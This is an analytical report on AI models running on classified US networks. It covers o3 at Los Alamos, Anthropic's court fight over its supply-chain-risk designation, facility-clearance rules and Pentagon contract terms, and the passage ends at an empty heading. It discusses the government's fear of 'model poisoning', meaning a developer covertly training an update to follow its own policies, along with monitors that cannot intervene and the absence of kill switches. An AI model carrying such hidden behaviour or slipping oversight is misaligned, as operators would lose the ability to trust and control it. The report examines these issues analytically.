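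Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Joshua Keating wrote the article after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery. The installation itself has firmer support, because Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, though it did not describe how the weights got there.

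The laboratory said that Venado had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", and Keating dated the move to August. If both are right, OpenAI carried the weights to Venado while scientists were still using it for general research, and the laboratory later moved the whole machine, weights included, to the classified network.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI, so the laboratory already had the computing power a large model needs. The laboratory also holds the copy of the model. The government owns the laboratory, but a contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the NNSA. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, access the model from their desktop computers. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages and how to defend against biological threats. Gary Grider,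 who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

The move also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado, which is one reason the laboratory wanted two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Keating reported that one would be used for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science, and that both should start work in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, NNSA (2026) still described them in the future tense. A laboratory that runs models on its own machine has to buy another if it needs both a classified and an unclassified service.

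Keating also wrote that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests had become training data for AI, but he did not say for which models. If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on the data, the altered weights might contain nuclear secrets, and OpenAI could not simply take them back.

OpenAI thus had a model on a classified network six months before it announced its Pentagon agreement. Venado belongs to the Department of Energy, so this is consistent with reports that Claude was then the only model on the Defense Department's classified systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, claimed that the company was also the first frontier developer at the national laboratories.

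### Use and replacement behind an air gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, but it can still be large. Venado's users work in New Mexico and California, and their prompts and the model's answers travel over the laboratories' closed network. Any logs also stay on that network.

The developer therefore loses its telemetry, the automatic reports that a running product sends to its maker. With a commercial service, a developer can see errors as they occur, notice abuse and compare a new version with the old one. Behind an air gap, it relies on what people are allowed to tell it. The district court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its model. At Los Alamos, OpenAI planned for researchers with security clearances to review selected uses and advise on safety. This would give the company some knowledge, but only through people who must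 keep the details secret.

This protects the government's information but makes faults harder to fix. If a model misreads a certain kind of intelligence report, the analyst cannot send the report to the developer. Someone has to reproduce the error with unclassified material or find a cleared engineer who may see the original. Some faults will probably go unreported because neither option is worth the effort. The model also cannot search the web, so it has no information about events after its training unless the agency supplies newer documents.

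Updates are slower for similar reasons. A developer can change its commercial service overnight, but on a classified network, each new version of the model and each repair to the software around it must be packed, checked, transferred and approved again. OpenAI's announcement in January 2025 left the choice of model open, and the weights of o3 arrived about four months later. Later updates may be faster than this first installation, but the delay indicates how easily a classified copy can fall behind a commercial product that changes every few months.

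Switching to another developer's model takes more work than replacing a file. People will have written instructions for the old model, connected it to databases and learned which of its answers to distrust. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so they have to test each task again. The department's move from Claude to its rivals involved many such systems and took more than seven months.

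The old model can meanwhile keep running, because it does not need the developer's servers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a deployed model, and people disagree about whether a developer should have one. During the dispute, Amodei repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems. Even after everyone has stopped using a model, its weights remain until the operator erases them from its servers and backups, and the developer cannot check from outside whether the operator has done so.

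## Who controls a model once it is on a classified network?

Whoever operates the classified computers controls the copy of the model on them. The developer can influence the model only through training before delivery and through later versions that the operator agrees to install. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Department of Defense, in which both sides had to explain what the company could do to Claude once the military had it.

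The lawsuits began when Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on Claude, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and allow "all lawful uses". According to the Free Press Journal, the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted to do either but said that no company would dictate terms to it.

### Two designations under two laws

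On March 3, 2026, after the deadline for an agreement passed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system.

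The other law is section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of the risk is similar but also covers extracting data. It lets the secretary bar a supplier from the department's contracts and subcontracts, and a designation can lead an interagency council to remove the supplier's products government-wide. When Congress passed the law, the recent examples of this risk were Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier designation under section 4713.

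Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California, so two courts examined much the same facts.

Both designations are narrower than what Hegseth first announced. On February 27 he said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that a section 3252 designation could cover only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. The government later conceded in California that no statute supported the wider ban.

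### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, gives the fullest account of the company's technical position. The company said that because it had "no back door or remote kill switch", it could influence how the military's Claude behaved only before the department put it into operation.

This account comes from Anthropic's executives, who had a strong interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the department and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted the account if it were wrong, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they did not. The account is therefore good evidence about Claude on the department's networks, but it does not show how other developers' models are set up.

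Anthropic also said that to update Claude it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas conventional software can get a small patch that fixes one fault. It said the cloud providers and the department test the new model before the department decides when to install it.

The testers give the model prompts that imitate the work it will do, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, but it answers questions and responds to the department's feedback. The department can use the results to reject a model that performs badly, even though it cannot see how Anthropic trained the model.

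Anthropic's staff may still work on a classified system if the Pentagon invites them. In a declaration, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the company's cleared engineers as people who might affect a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work under its instructions and supervision. An engineer with that access might do harm or learn how the military uses Claude, so the company is not completely excluded, but the Pentagon can refuse or withdraw the access.

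Anthropic could also hear about military uses from its business partners. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor that supports the department, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. A developer that cannot see any prompts may still learn some details of a sensitive operation, but only if someone tells it.

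Anthropic's contractual power was similarly limited. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic denied that it wanted a role in approving operations and proposed contract language to rule one out. Even if Michael's account is accurate, an officer could have gone ahead without calling, and Anthropic could only have complained of a breach of contract if it ever found out.

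### The government turns to training and updates

The government initially made a much stronger claim about Anthropic's control. Its case for the section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, while he was negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Using a model does not change its weights, so such drift could happen only if the department installed a new version.

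On March 17 Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In another declaration a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time the two sides asked for a final judgment, the government was arguing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train a new version to follow the company's moral and policy judgments and deliver it as an ordinary update.

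The new argument was more plausible than the old one because Anthropic controls Claude's training. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse requests about autonomous weapons, testers could discover this by making such requests. But they might miss subtly wrong answers that the model gave only in rare circumstances.

However, the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such sabotage. Michael said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but the government did not claim to have found any. The district court added that a possible fault in a future model was not an emergency, since the department decides when to install it.

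The government also gave conflicting reasons for the designation. In March it told the California court that it would not have made the designation if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" term. It later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contractual rights. If that was the danger, accepting the term would not have removed it, because a company willing to sabotage its product would presumably also be willing to sign.

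Anthropic made this point to the D.C. Circuit and argued that the remaining concerns applied equally to its competitors. For example, the department had named Anthropic's foreign employees as a risk, but many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic won its California case on August 27. The district court held that the administration had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it for publicly criticizing the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that section 3252 is meant for covert sabotage, not for a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The court set aside the designation but left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

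The court also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The department had also skipped a safeguard in its own rules, which called for the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence rather than Michael.

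The court found that the government had given no concrete reason to think Anthropic would poison a model, and noted that many of the military's technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update. It did not find that a developer is unable to do so, which makes the ruling weaker as evidence about model security than as a criticism of the government.

The D.C. Circuit looked more closely at updates from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the judges told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". They also refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, partly because the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which has built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful. The judges decided that the burden of making the military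 keep an unwanted supplier during a war outweighed Anthropic's likely financial losses.

At the oral argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, setting aside the "kill switch in real time", the government would still be worried because "The model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well add new red lines. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

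On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In his view, balancing the risks of a new technology was up to the secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, but it almost certainly meant "did not". The printed wording would support the majority, and Henderson had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the oral argument.

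The two courts disagreed mainly about how far to trust the secretary's judgment, and less about the technology. Anthropic had no access to a running model, but it still lost in the D.C. Circuit because Katsas thought the model's unpredictability was a concern even without a kill switch. The California court considered the same unpredictability but wanted a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. The laws and their histories also differ, so the D.C. Circuit did not simply overrule the California judgment.

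On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposes. Meanwhile, the section 4713 designation alone is enough to keep Anthropic out of the department's contracts.

### OpenAI describes a more active role

In February, OpenAI described a cloud-only deployment with its own safety systems and cleared staff, which would give the company a more active role. The table compares this deployment with what the California court found about Claude. The last two entries for OpenAI are inferences from its description and from how classified networks work.

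| | Claude on the department's networks | OpenAI's models, as the company described them in February |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms and approved cloud services | In the cloud only |
| Safeguards during use | Behavior learned in training, and a monitor that scores prompts but cannot intervene | Behavior learned in training, and OpenAI's own safety systems |
| What the developer can see | Neither the prompts nor the monitor's scores | Probably whatever the department lets OpenAI's cleared staff see |
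| What the developer can change | Nothing in a running model, though it can offer a new version | Probably the safety systems as well as new versions, if the department approves each change |

The cloud-only condition keeps the weights off drones and other equipment in the field. This makes it harder to build a weapon that runs the model without a connection to a data center, but it does not prevent a connected weapon from using the model's answers.

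OpenAI's safety systems could matter more than the monitor in Claude Gov. A filter that checks incoming requests can block them before the model answers, which that monitor could not do. Cleared staff could also see problems that engineers outside the network would never learn about. But both the filter and the staff would be inside the government's authorization boundary, so OpenAI would need the department's permission to use either.

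In a leaked message to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". This is weak evidence, because he wrote it within hours of the department's break with Anthropic and about the competitor that was replacing his company. OpenAI's description comes from an equally interested party. OpenAI also later amended the agreement, so the current terms may differ.

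If the description is accurate, OpenAI has more influence over a running model than Anthropic ever had. The department accepted this from OpenAI in the same week that it accused Anthropic of seeking "an operational veto". Its dispute with Anthropic was therefore probably not about technical control. The department objected to Anthropic openly reserving the right to forbid lawful uses, even though Anthropic had no way to enforce the prohibition.

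### The remedy was exclusion

By the end of the litigation, the government was describing a danger that arises in Anthropic's offices and data centers, where it trains Claude. But the measures Hegseth took under the two laws only excluded the company's products. They did not require Anthropic to protect its training data, restrict who could change the weights, or let government inspectors examine how it made the model.

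Excluding a supplier protects the department if that supplier wants to sabotage it, but does much less to stop a spy or disloyal employee from tampering with a model at a company the department trusts. That company could unknowingly deliver a model just as dangerous as the one the government warned about. The department came closest to raising this problem when it mentioned foreign employees, but it cited them as a reason to exclude Anthropic, not as a reason to set security rules for everyone who trains a model for the military.

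Anthropic did not ask for such rules either. It argued that the department should have considered less drastic measures, such as declining to renew contracts, setting conditions for accepting a model, limiting what contractors could do with Claude, or confining any ban to systems that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Acceptance conditions could include better tests of the finished model, but none of the four suggestions dealt with security where Anthropic builds it.

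Before the dispute, the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. But the government argued in court that it could not trust the company's next model, so it evidently did not take the clearance as assurance about how the company would train it.

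## What does a facility clearance cover?

A facility clearance covers how a company handles government secrets, mainly the people with access to them and the places where those people work. It does not cover the company's other property, so Anthropic's Top Secret clearance does not certify how well the company guards its own secrets.

### How a company becomes eligible

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the industrial security program for the Department of Defense and for civilian agencies that have agreements with it. After a government office or cleared contractor sponsors a company, DCSA sends it a welcome email with two deadlines. Governance documents and forms are due on day 20. Requests to investigate senior officials, along with the officials' fingerprints, are due on day 45. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a 2026 guide on a job site for cleared workers,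 quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline" for the rest of the process.

The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists the conditions for a facility clearance. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful business conduct, and employ enough cleared people to run its security program. Foreign ownership must be within limits that DCSA accepts, and the top manager and security officers need personal clearances.

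DCSA must also judge that the company does not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". This condition is broad enough that DCSA could perhaps refuse a developer that protected its model weights poorly. But the rule sets no standard for protecting a contractor's own unclassified technology, so the developer could not know in advance what would satisfy DCSA.

A government office can also ask for a limited clearance that covers one narrowly defined contract. DCSA confirms such a clearance only to the office that requested it, which makes it even harder for outsiders to find out who holds one.

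A clearance lasts until DCSA ends it. If DCSA invalidates the clearance, the company cannot bid for new classified contracts, though it can continue existing ones if the customer agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. The company must then return the government's classified material or dispose of it as instructed. An AI developer whose clearance was revoked would lose access to classified information but keep its unclassified weights.

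### Eligibility, storage and processing

A company needs separate approval to store classified material, so it can hold a Top Secret clearance without keeping any in its offices. Its cleared staff then work at government bases or at a partner's site. ISI's *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances* explains that contractors call such a company's premises a "non-possessing" facility, while a "possessing" facility stores classified material on site. The storage approval can be at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level.

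A facility approved to store classified information still cannot put it on a computer system until an official of the overseeing agency has assessed and authorized that system. The company must also appoint a security manager for its classified systems, who needs a clearance as high as the most sensitive information on them. A developer that keeps Secret reports in an approved safe could therefore read them in an approved room, but it could not fine-tune a model on them with the chips it uses for commercial training.

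Compartmented intelligence requires a more specialized room, a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The government accredits SCIFs under rules from the Director of National Intelligence. A developer's employee may work in a customer's SCIF for years even if the developer has none of its own.

### What a cleared company must do

The company's senior management official is accountable for the security program and cannot pass that accountability to a subordinate. This official appoints an insider-threat official and a facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified information. One person may hold both positions. Except in unusual circumstances, all these officials must be US citizens.

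The eCFR requires a contractor to carry out the rule's provisions "at each of its cleared facility locations". A branch office needs clearance only if people there need classified access. People at a commercial data center used to train models on unclassified data normally do not need that access, so most of the duties do not apply there.

| Duty | People it covers | Places, computers and information it covers |
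|---|---|---|
| Appoint security officials | The senior official, facility security officer and insider-threat official | The company's classified operations |
| Run an insider-threat program | Cleared staff | Any company or government resource they may use, if its misuse could harm national security |
| Give security training | Cleared staff, including those at government sites | The handling of classified information |
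| Store material safely | Only people with a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know may have access | Approved containers, vaults and rooms |
| Process material safely | The system's users and its security manager | Computers and networks approved for classified information |
| Inspect itself at least once a year | Management and those who do classified work | Classified activity, information and systems, plus the insider-threat program |
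| Accept government inspections | Potentially all employees | Potentially all of the company's premises, to check that it protects classified information |

The insider-threat program covers "insiders," which the rule defines as cleared people with authorized access to company or government resources. An uncleared researcher is therefore not an insider, even if she can copy a developer's most valuable model. The company may watch all its staff for signs of theft, but this rule does not require it to.

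It is less certain whether the definition of an insider threat covers a cleared researcher who steals unclassified weights for a foreign government. The theft could well harm national security, which is the general test. However, the definition counts harm to a company's own information only to the extent that the information affects the duty to protect classified information. A cautious security officer would report the theft anyway, because it casts doubt on whether the researcher should have a clearance.

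Government inspections have the widest physical reach. DCSA usually gives notice, but it can arrive unannounced and examine "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". An inspector could in principle open a cabinet at a training site to look for misplaced Secret papers. But the inspection checks how the contractor protects classified information, and the rule contains no standard for judging the locks, networks or staff that protect model weights in the same building.

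The program does not cover even controlled unclassified information. DCSA may check how a company protects it during the same visit, but only if a classified contract also covers that information and DCSA has told the company what it will assess.

### Do any reporting duties extend to uncleared staff or unclassified systems?

The broadest duty in the eCFR's *Reporting requirements* is to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at any of the contractor's locations, whether or not the site or the staff involved are cleared. Such a report can concern activity on unclassified systems. If a developer learned that a foreign spy was copying model weights from its commercial data center, it would have to write to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy.

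The duty still has several gaps. It applies only to information that comes to the company's attention, so a company with poor monitoring may have nothing to report. The rule does not define espionage, which plainly includes theft on behalf of a foreign government but may not include theft by a criminal or a commercial rival. A developer that trains on rented servers could also question whether the data center that houses them is one of "its locations". Because the duty is to report, a company can meet it in full even after the weights have been stolen.

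Suspicious contacts are a narrower category. A contractor must report efforts to draw information from a cleared employee, contacts that suggest a foreign intelligence service is targeting that employee, and attempts to enter its cleared facility without permission. If a foreign intelligence officer befriends an uncleared researcher and asks about training methods, the company has no duty to report this as a suspicious contact unless the officer is also trying to reach classified information or the cleared facility. The company may still have to tell the FBI if the approach looks like possible espionage at one of its sites.

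Reports about an employee's character or conduct cover only cleared employees. But the company must report changes in its ownership, senior officials or foreign ties even if they are unrelated to its classified projects, because those changes can affect its eligibility.

A cleared defense contractor must immediately report a cyber incident, such as a computer intrusion, on a classified system that DCSA has approved. On unclassified systems, it reports what its contracts require. The eCFR's *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures* puts a reporting requirement into every type of defense agreement under which covered defense information (roughly, sensitive but unclassified information connected with defense work) is on the contractor's systems or passes through them. The requirement also applies to contractors that provide "operationally critical support". Because it comes from the agreement,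 a company without a facility clearance can have the same duty.

After a reportable intrusion, military investigators may ask for access to more of the company's equipment and information. The company only has to give them what they need to find out whether information created by or for the department was taken, and if so, which. If the thieves took only the commercial weights, the investigators could establish that no department information was taken and would then have no further right of access under this rule.

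### How a subsidiary can hold the clearance

A branch office is part of the same legal company as its headquarters, so the headquarters needs a clearance at least as high as any branch's. A subsidiary is a separate legal company, and DCSA examines it separately from its parent. If DCSA decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

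DCSA can instead let the subsidiary formally exclude its parent. The subsidiary's board resolves that the parent will not need or have classified access and cannot adversely affect the subsidiary's work on classified contracts. The *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), published by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, includes a model resolution for excluding a corporate organization. According to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, some companies set up subsidiaries purely for government business with these restrictions in mind.

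If an AI developer's subsidiary holds the clearance while its excluded parent trains the models, the few duties that extend beyond cleared work might not apply to the parent. The rule defines a "contractor" as the entity that has been found eligible, so the duty to report espionage covers the subsidiary's locations but not the parent's laboratories.

The model resolution also fits poorly with how AI companies work. A holding company that leaves its subsidiary alone can easily say that it does not affect classified work, but a parent that trains the model its subsidiary delivers can say so less easily, because every new version changes the product that the classified customer receives. DCSA would have to decide whether that counts as influence over the subsidiary's "policies or practices".

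Google may have such an arrangement. A Google job notice, *Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer, Public Sector* (2025 copy), describes managing security for "multiple large-scale classified agreements" under the industrial security rules and the policies of Google Public Sector, Google's government business. This suggests that Google Public Sector runs the classified program. The arrangement remains a guess, because no public document appears to show that Google or its parent, Alphabet, has been formally excluded.

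### When the developer needs no clearance

A developer usually needs no facility clearance if its employees never need access to classified information. For example, a cleared cloud company might sign the classified contract, license the weights from the developer and run the model itself. The cloud company would need the clearance, the storage approval and the authorized computers. The developer would supply an unclassified file, as a chipmaker supplies unclassified chips.

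The result changes if the developer signs the classified contract and hires the cloud company as its subcontractor. The rule requires a prime contractor to hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see anything classified. The developer can therefore have different duties for two identical installations, depending on who signed with the government.

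Repairs can also require a clearance, because "access" means the ability and opportunity to learn classified information. Someone who does not need the information still has access if physical barriers cannot stop them from seeing or hearing it. An engineer could still give general advice by telephone without a clearance.

Anthropic's early job notices fit this pattern. In about November 2024, Anthropic advertised for a *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* to put its government security program into effect. By February 2025, its notice for a *Head of Public Sector Security* still described the job as designing and building a program that met the industrial security rules. Agencies that do classified work had started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's partners may therefore have supplied the clearances for the first classified deployments, but the notices do not prove this, because the company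 could already have had a clearance and been expanding a small program.

The job posting for a facility security officer also linked the role to testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Such tests can require classified knowledge even if the government never buys the model, so a developer may want a clearance for safety research as well as for government sales.

### Evidence that the four developers are cleared

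Contractors are not allowed to use their clearances to promote themselves, so much of the public evidence comes from job postings. These need careful reading because a posting describes what a company wants an employee to do, which may include building something that does not exist yet, and copies on job sites often have uncertain dates.

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic because the court record describes a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's job posting *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, in an August 2026 copy, says that its industrial security team "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances" and handles contracts with the military and intelligence agencies, some of which involve compartmented information. The new employee would be the team's second hire since the program began, which suggests that a clearance program can be a small part of a large AI company.

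That notice appeared about five months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. DCSA decides separately whether a company is eligible for classified access, so Anthropic could keep its clearance after the designation. The notice suggests that Anthropic did keep it, or at least expected to, but does not show whether the company has approval to store classified material in its own offices.

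OpenAI says in its account of its Pentagon agreement that "cleared OpenAI personnel" take part in the deployment. This is good evidence that OpenAI has a facility clearance, because a contractor's employees normally cannot get classified access until DCSA has found the company eligible. It is not conclusive, since agencies can grant access to individuals outside the industrial security program.

The job notices make the conclusion more likely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* described a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance and access work. The job included monitoring cleared contractors and keeping records in the government's systems for tracking people's clearances. OpenAI also appears to have secure rooms or to be building them. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Industrial Security (CSSO/CPSO)* included work on building and accrediting such rooms. By late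 November, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* covered running and modifying facilities for compartmented intelligence and special access programs. Neither notice identifies a room that the government has approved.

Google's 2025 notice is also good evidence that some part of the company is cleared, since a contractor can hardly manage several classified agreements without a clearance. The work covered SCIFs and data center buildings. Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that Google's cloud had been approved at both levels. That approval applies to the cloud service, not the company, although running the service at Google's own sites would require cleared staff. None of this shows that the people who train Gemini have clearances.

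The record shows more clearly that xAI prepared for a facility clearance than that it received one. An August 2025 copy of xAI's *Facility Security Officer* sought a manager for the company's clearance program and asked for the government course for possessing facilities, which suggests that xAI planned to store classified material on its own premises. Axios reported the company's classified agreement in February 2026. A month later, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) described work on classified systems at several sites and noted that "Each site needs accreditation".

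In another notice, *Member of Technical Staff*, xAI asked for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence and up to 75% travel to classified computing facilities. The engineer would train the customer's staff and help plan changes to classified systems. As this role shows, a company can do much of its classified work away from its own offices.

xAI's place within SpaceX makes its status harder to establish. SpaceX's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* (2026), posted on May 29, shows that SpaceX runs an industrial security program in Hawthorne, California. It does not show whether SpaceX's clearance covers xAI's staff. If xAI is still a separate legal company, DCSA has to assess it separately. If SpaceX has absorbed it, its offices may instead count as branches.

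### A hypothetical developer with 5,000 staff

A hypothetical AI developer is a single legal entity with 5,000 employees, 100 of whom have clearances. It has a Top Secret facility clearance and one secure room at headquarters, which is approved to store Secret material and has an authorized computer. Forty of the cleared employees use the room, and the other sixty maintain models at government sites. The company trains its commercial models at three data centers it owns, where it does no classified work.

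| Part of the company | Inside the clearance rules | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cleared staff | Security training, the insider-threat program, and reports on their conduct and suspicious contacts | Most of their unclassified work on commercial models |
| 4,900 uncleared staff | The company must keep secrets from them; possible espionage involving them may require a report to the FBI | Clearance investigations, training for cleared staff, and routine reports about their contacts |
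| Secure room and its computer | Storage rules, system authorization and inspections | Top Secret material, which the room has no approval to hold |
| Government sites | The sixty employees who work there follow the host's security procedures | Control of the host's network and of the model installed on it |
| Three training sites | Reports to the FBI of possible espionage or sabotage, and possible searches for misplaced secrets | Any standard for protecting the servers, networks and training data |
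| Commercial weights | Only indirect effects, such as a report to the FBI about a spy who steals them | Who may copy them, where they are stored and how they are encrypted |

If an employee leaves a notebook classified Secret on a train, the company must immediately begin an inquiry, report to DCSA if it confirms a loss or suspected compromise, and later explain what it has done to prevent another. If it can identify the person responsible, it must also name them and describe any disciplinary action.

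If an intruder copies the commercial weights from one of the training sites, no classified information is lost, even though the file could be worth billions of dollars and contain the model that the government uses. The company must tell the FBI if it suspects espionage. Otherwise, the clearance rules may require no report, though a contract or another law might.

The company could narrow its duties further by moving the 100 cleared employees, the room and the classified contracts into a subsidiary. If DCSA agreed to exclude the parent, the three training sites would no longer belong to the cleared contractor. The clearance rule would then not require a report to the FBI even if a foreign spy stole the weights from those sites.

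## What do the contracts require on security?

A contract can require more of a company than the clearance rules do. For example, the Department of Defense could refuse to buy a model unless the developer encrypted the weights and let inspectors into its data centers. The best public evidence of what the department did ask for is more than 400 pages of contract papers. The Intercept obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

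### What the released papers show

The papers come from the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. All four agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting.

Under each agreement's "information sharing" provision, the department may give a company datasets for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the company gives the department access to its best language models, comments on the department's AI strategy, and briefings on how the models perform and where the technology is heading. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also play through imagined crises with the military in "tabletop exercises". Google agreed to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified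 briefings on how adversaries use AI.

These terms bring sensitive information into the companies, though they are not security clauses. A company needs cleared people to attend classified briefings, and it has to store any military dataset it receives on a computer. If the threat briefings cover foreign spies who steal technology, they might also help a developer guard its own models. The quoted text gives the briefings' purpose only as "to inform development / release of technologies", so a developer has no stated duty to act on a warning.

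The companies must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the department avoids "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far included little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies. She said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. Her objection would also apply to security, since a developer describing its own defenses has an incentive to make them sound strong.

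The only released agreement for classified networks is OpenAI's, dated February 27, 2026. Under it, OpenAI places engineers within the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations in a region or a particular field. OpenAI had already said that its cleared staff would take part, but the agreement shows that some may work alongside the units that use the model.

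The agreement also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely. The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of the model, the department's supervision of OpenAI, or something else. The government also redacted the descriptions of products and services that it added to the agreements as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce Google's and xAI's classified terms. The papers it had received from those two companies contained no oversight section, but that is poor evidence that their classified agreements lack one. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks, so it may have no equivalent document. The military used Claude largely through Palantir's platform, so any security terms for that work may be in Palantir's contracts,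 which the release did not include.

The public knows even less about the agreements with the companies that joined in May. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with Nvidia's agreement, who said it contained language on civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law. Like most of the terms made public, this language concerns what the military may do with a model. So does the wording OpenAI published from its own agreement, in which the department accepts that a limit on surveillance also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers.

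None of the clauses The Intercept quotes covers how a company must protect its weights or the computers it trains them on. This is only weak evidence that the agreements have no such clause, because the reporting concentrated on military uses of AI, and both sides would want the government to redact any description of how a developer guards its weights. The government would have little reason to redact standard security clauses, though, since their text is already public.

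### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

One released document calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document as a version of amendment P00003. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with that number on February 6, 2026.

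OpenAI said the released version was an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. A department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

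The department had not released the correct version when the article appeared, so outsiders could not check these denials. The Intercept has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The document is good evidence that someone in the department wanted a model that refused less, which Anthropic had already offered in Claude Gov, but it does little to show that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted that section's text.

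### Other transaction agreements

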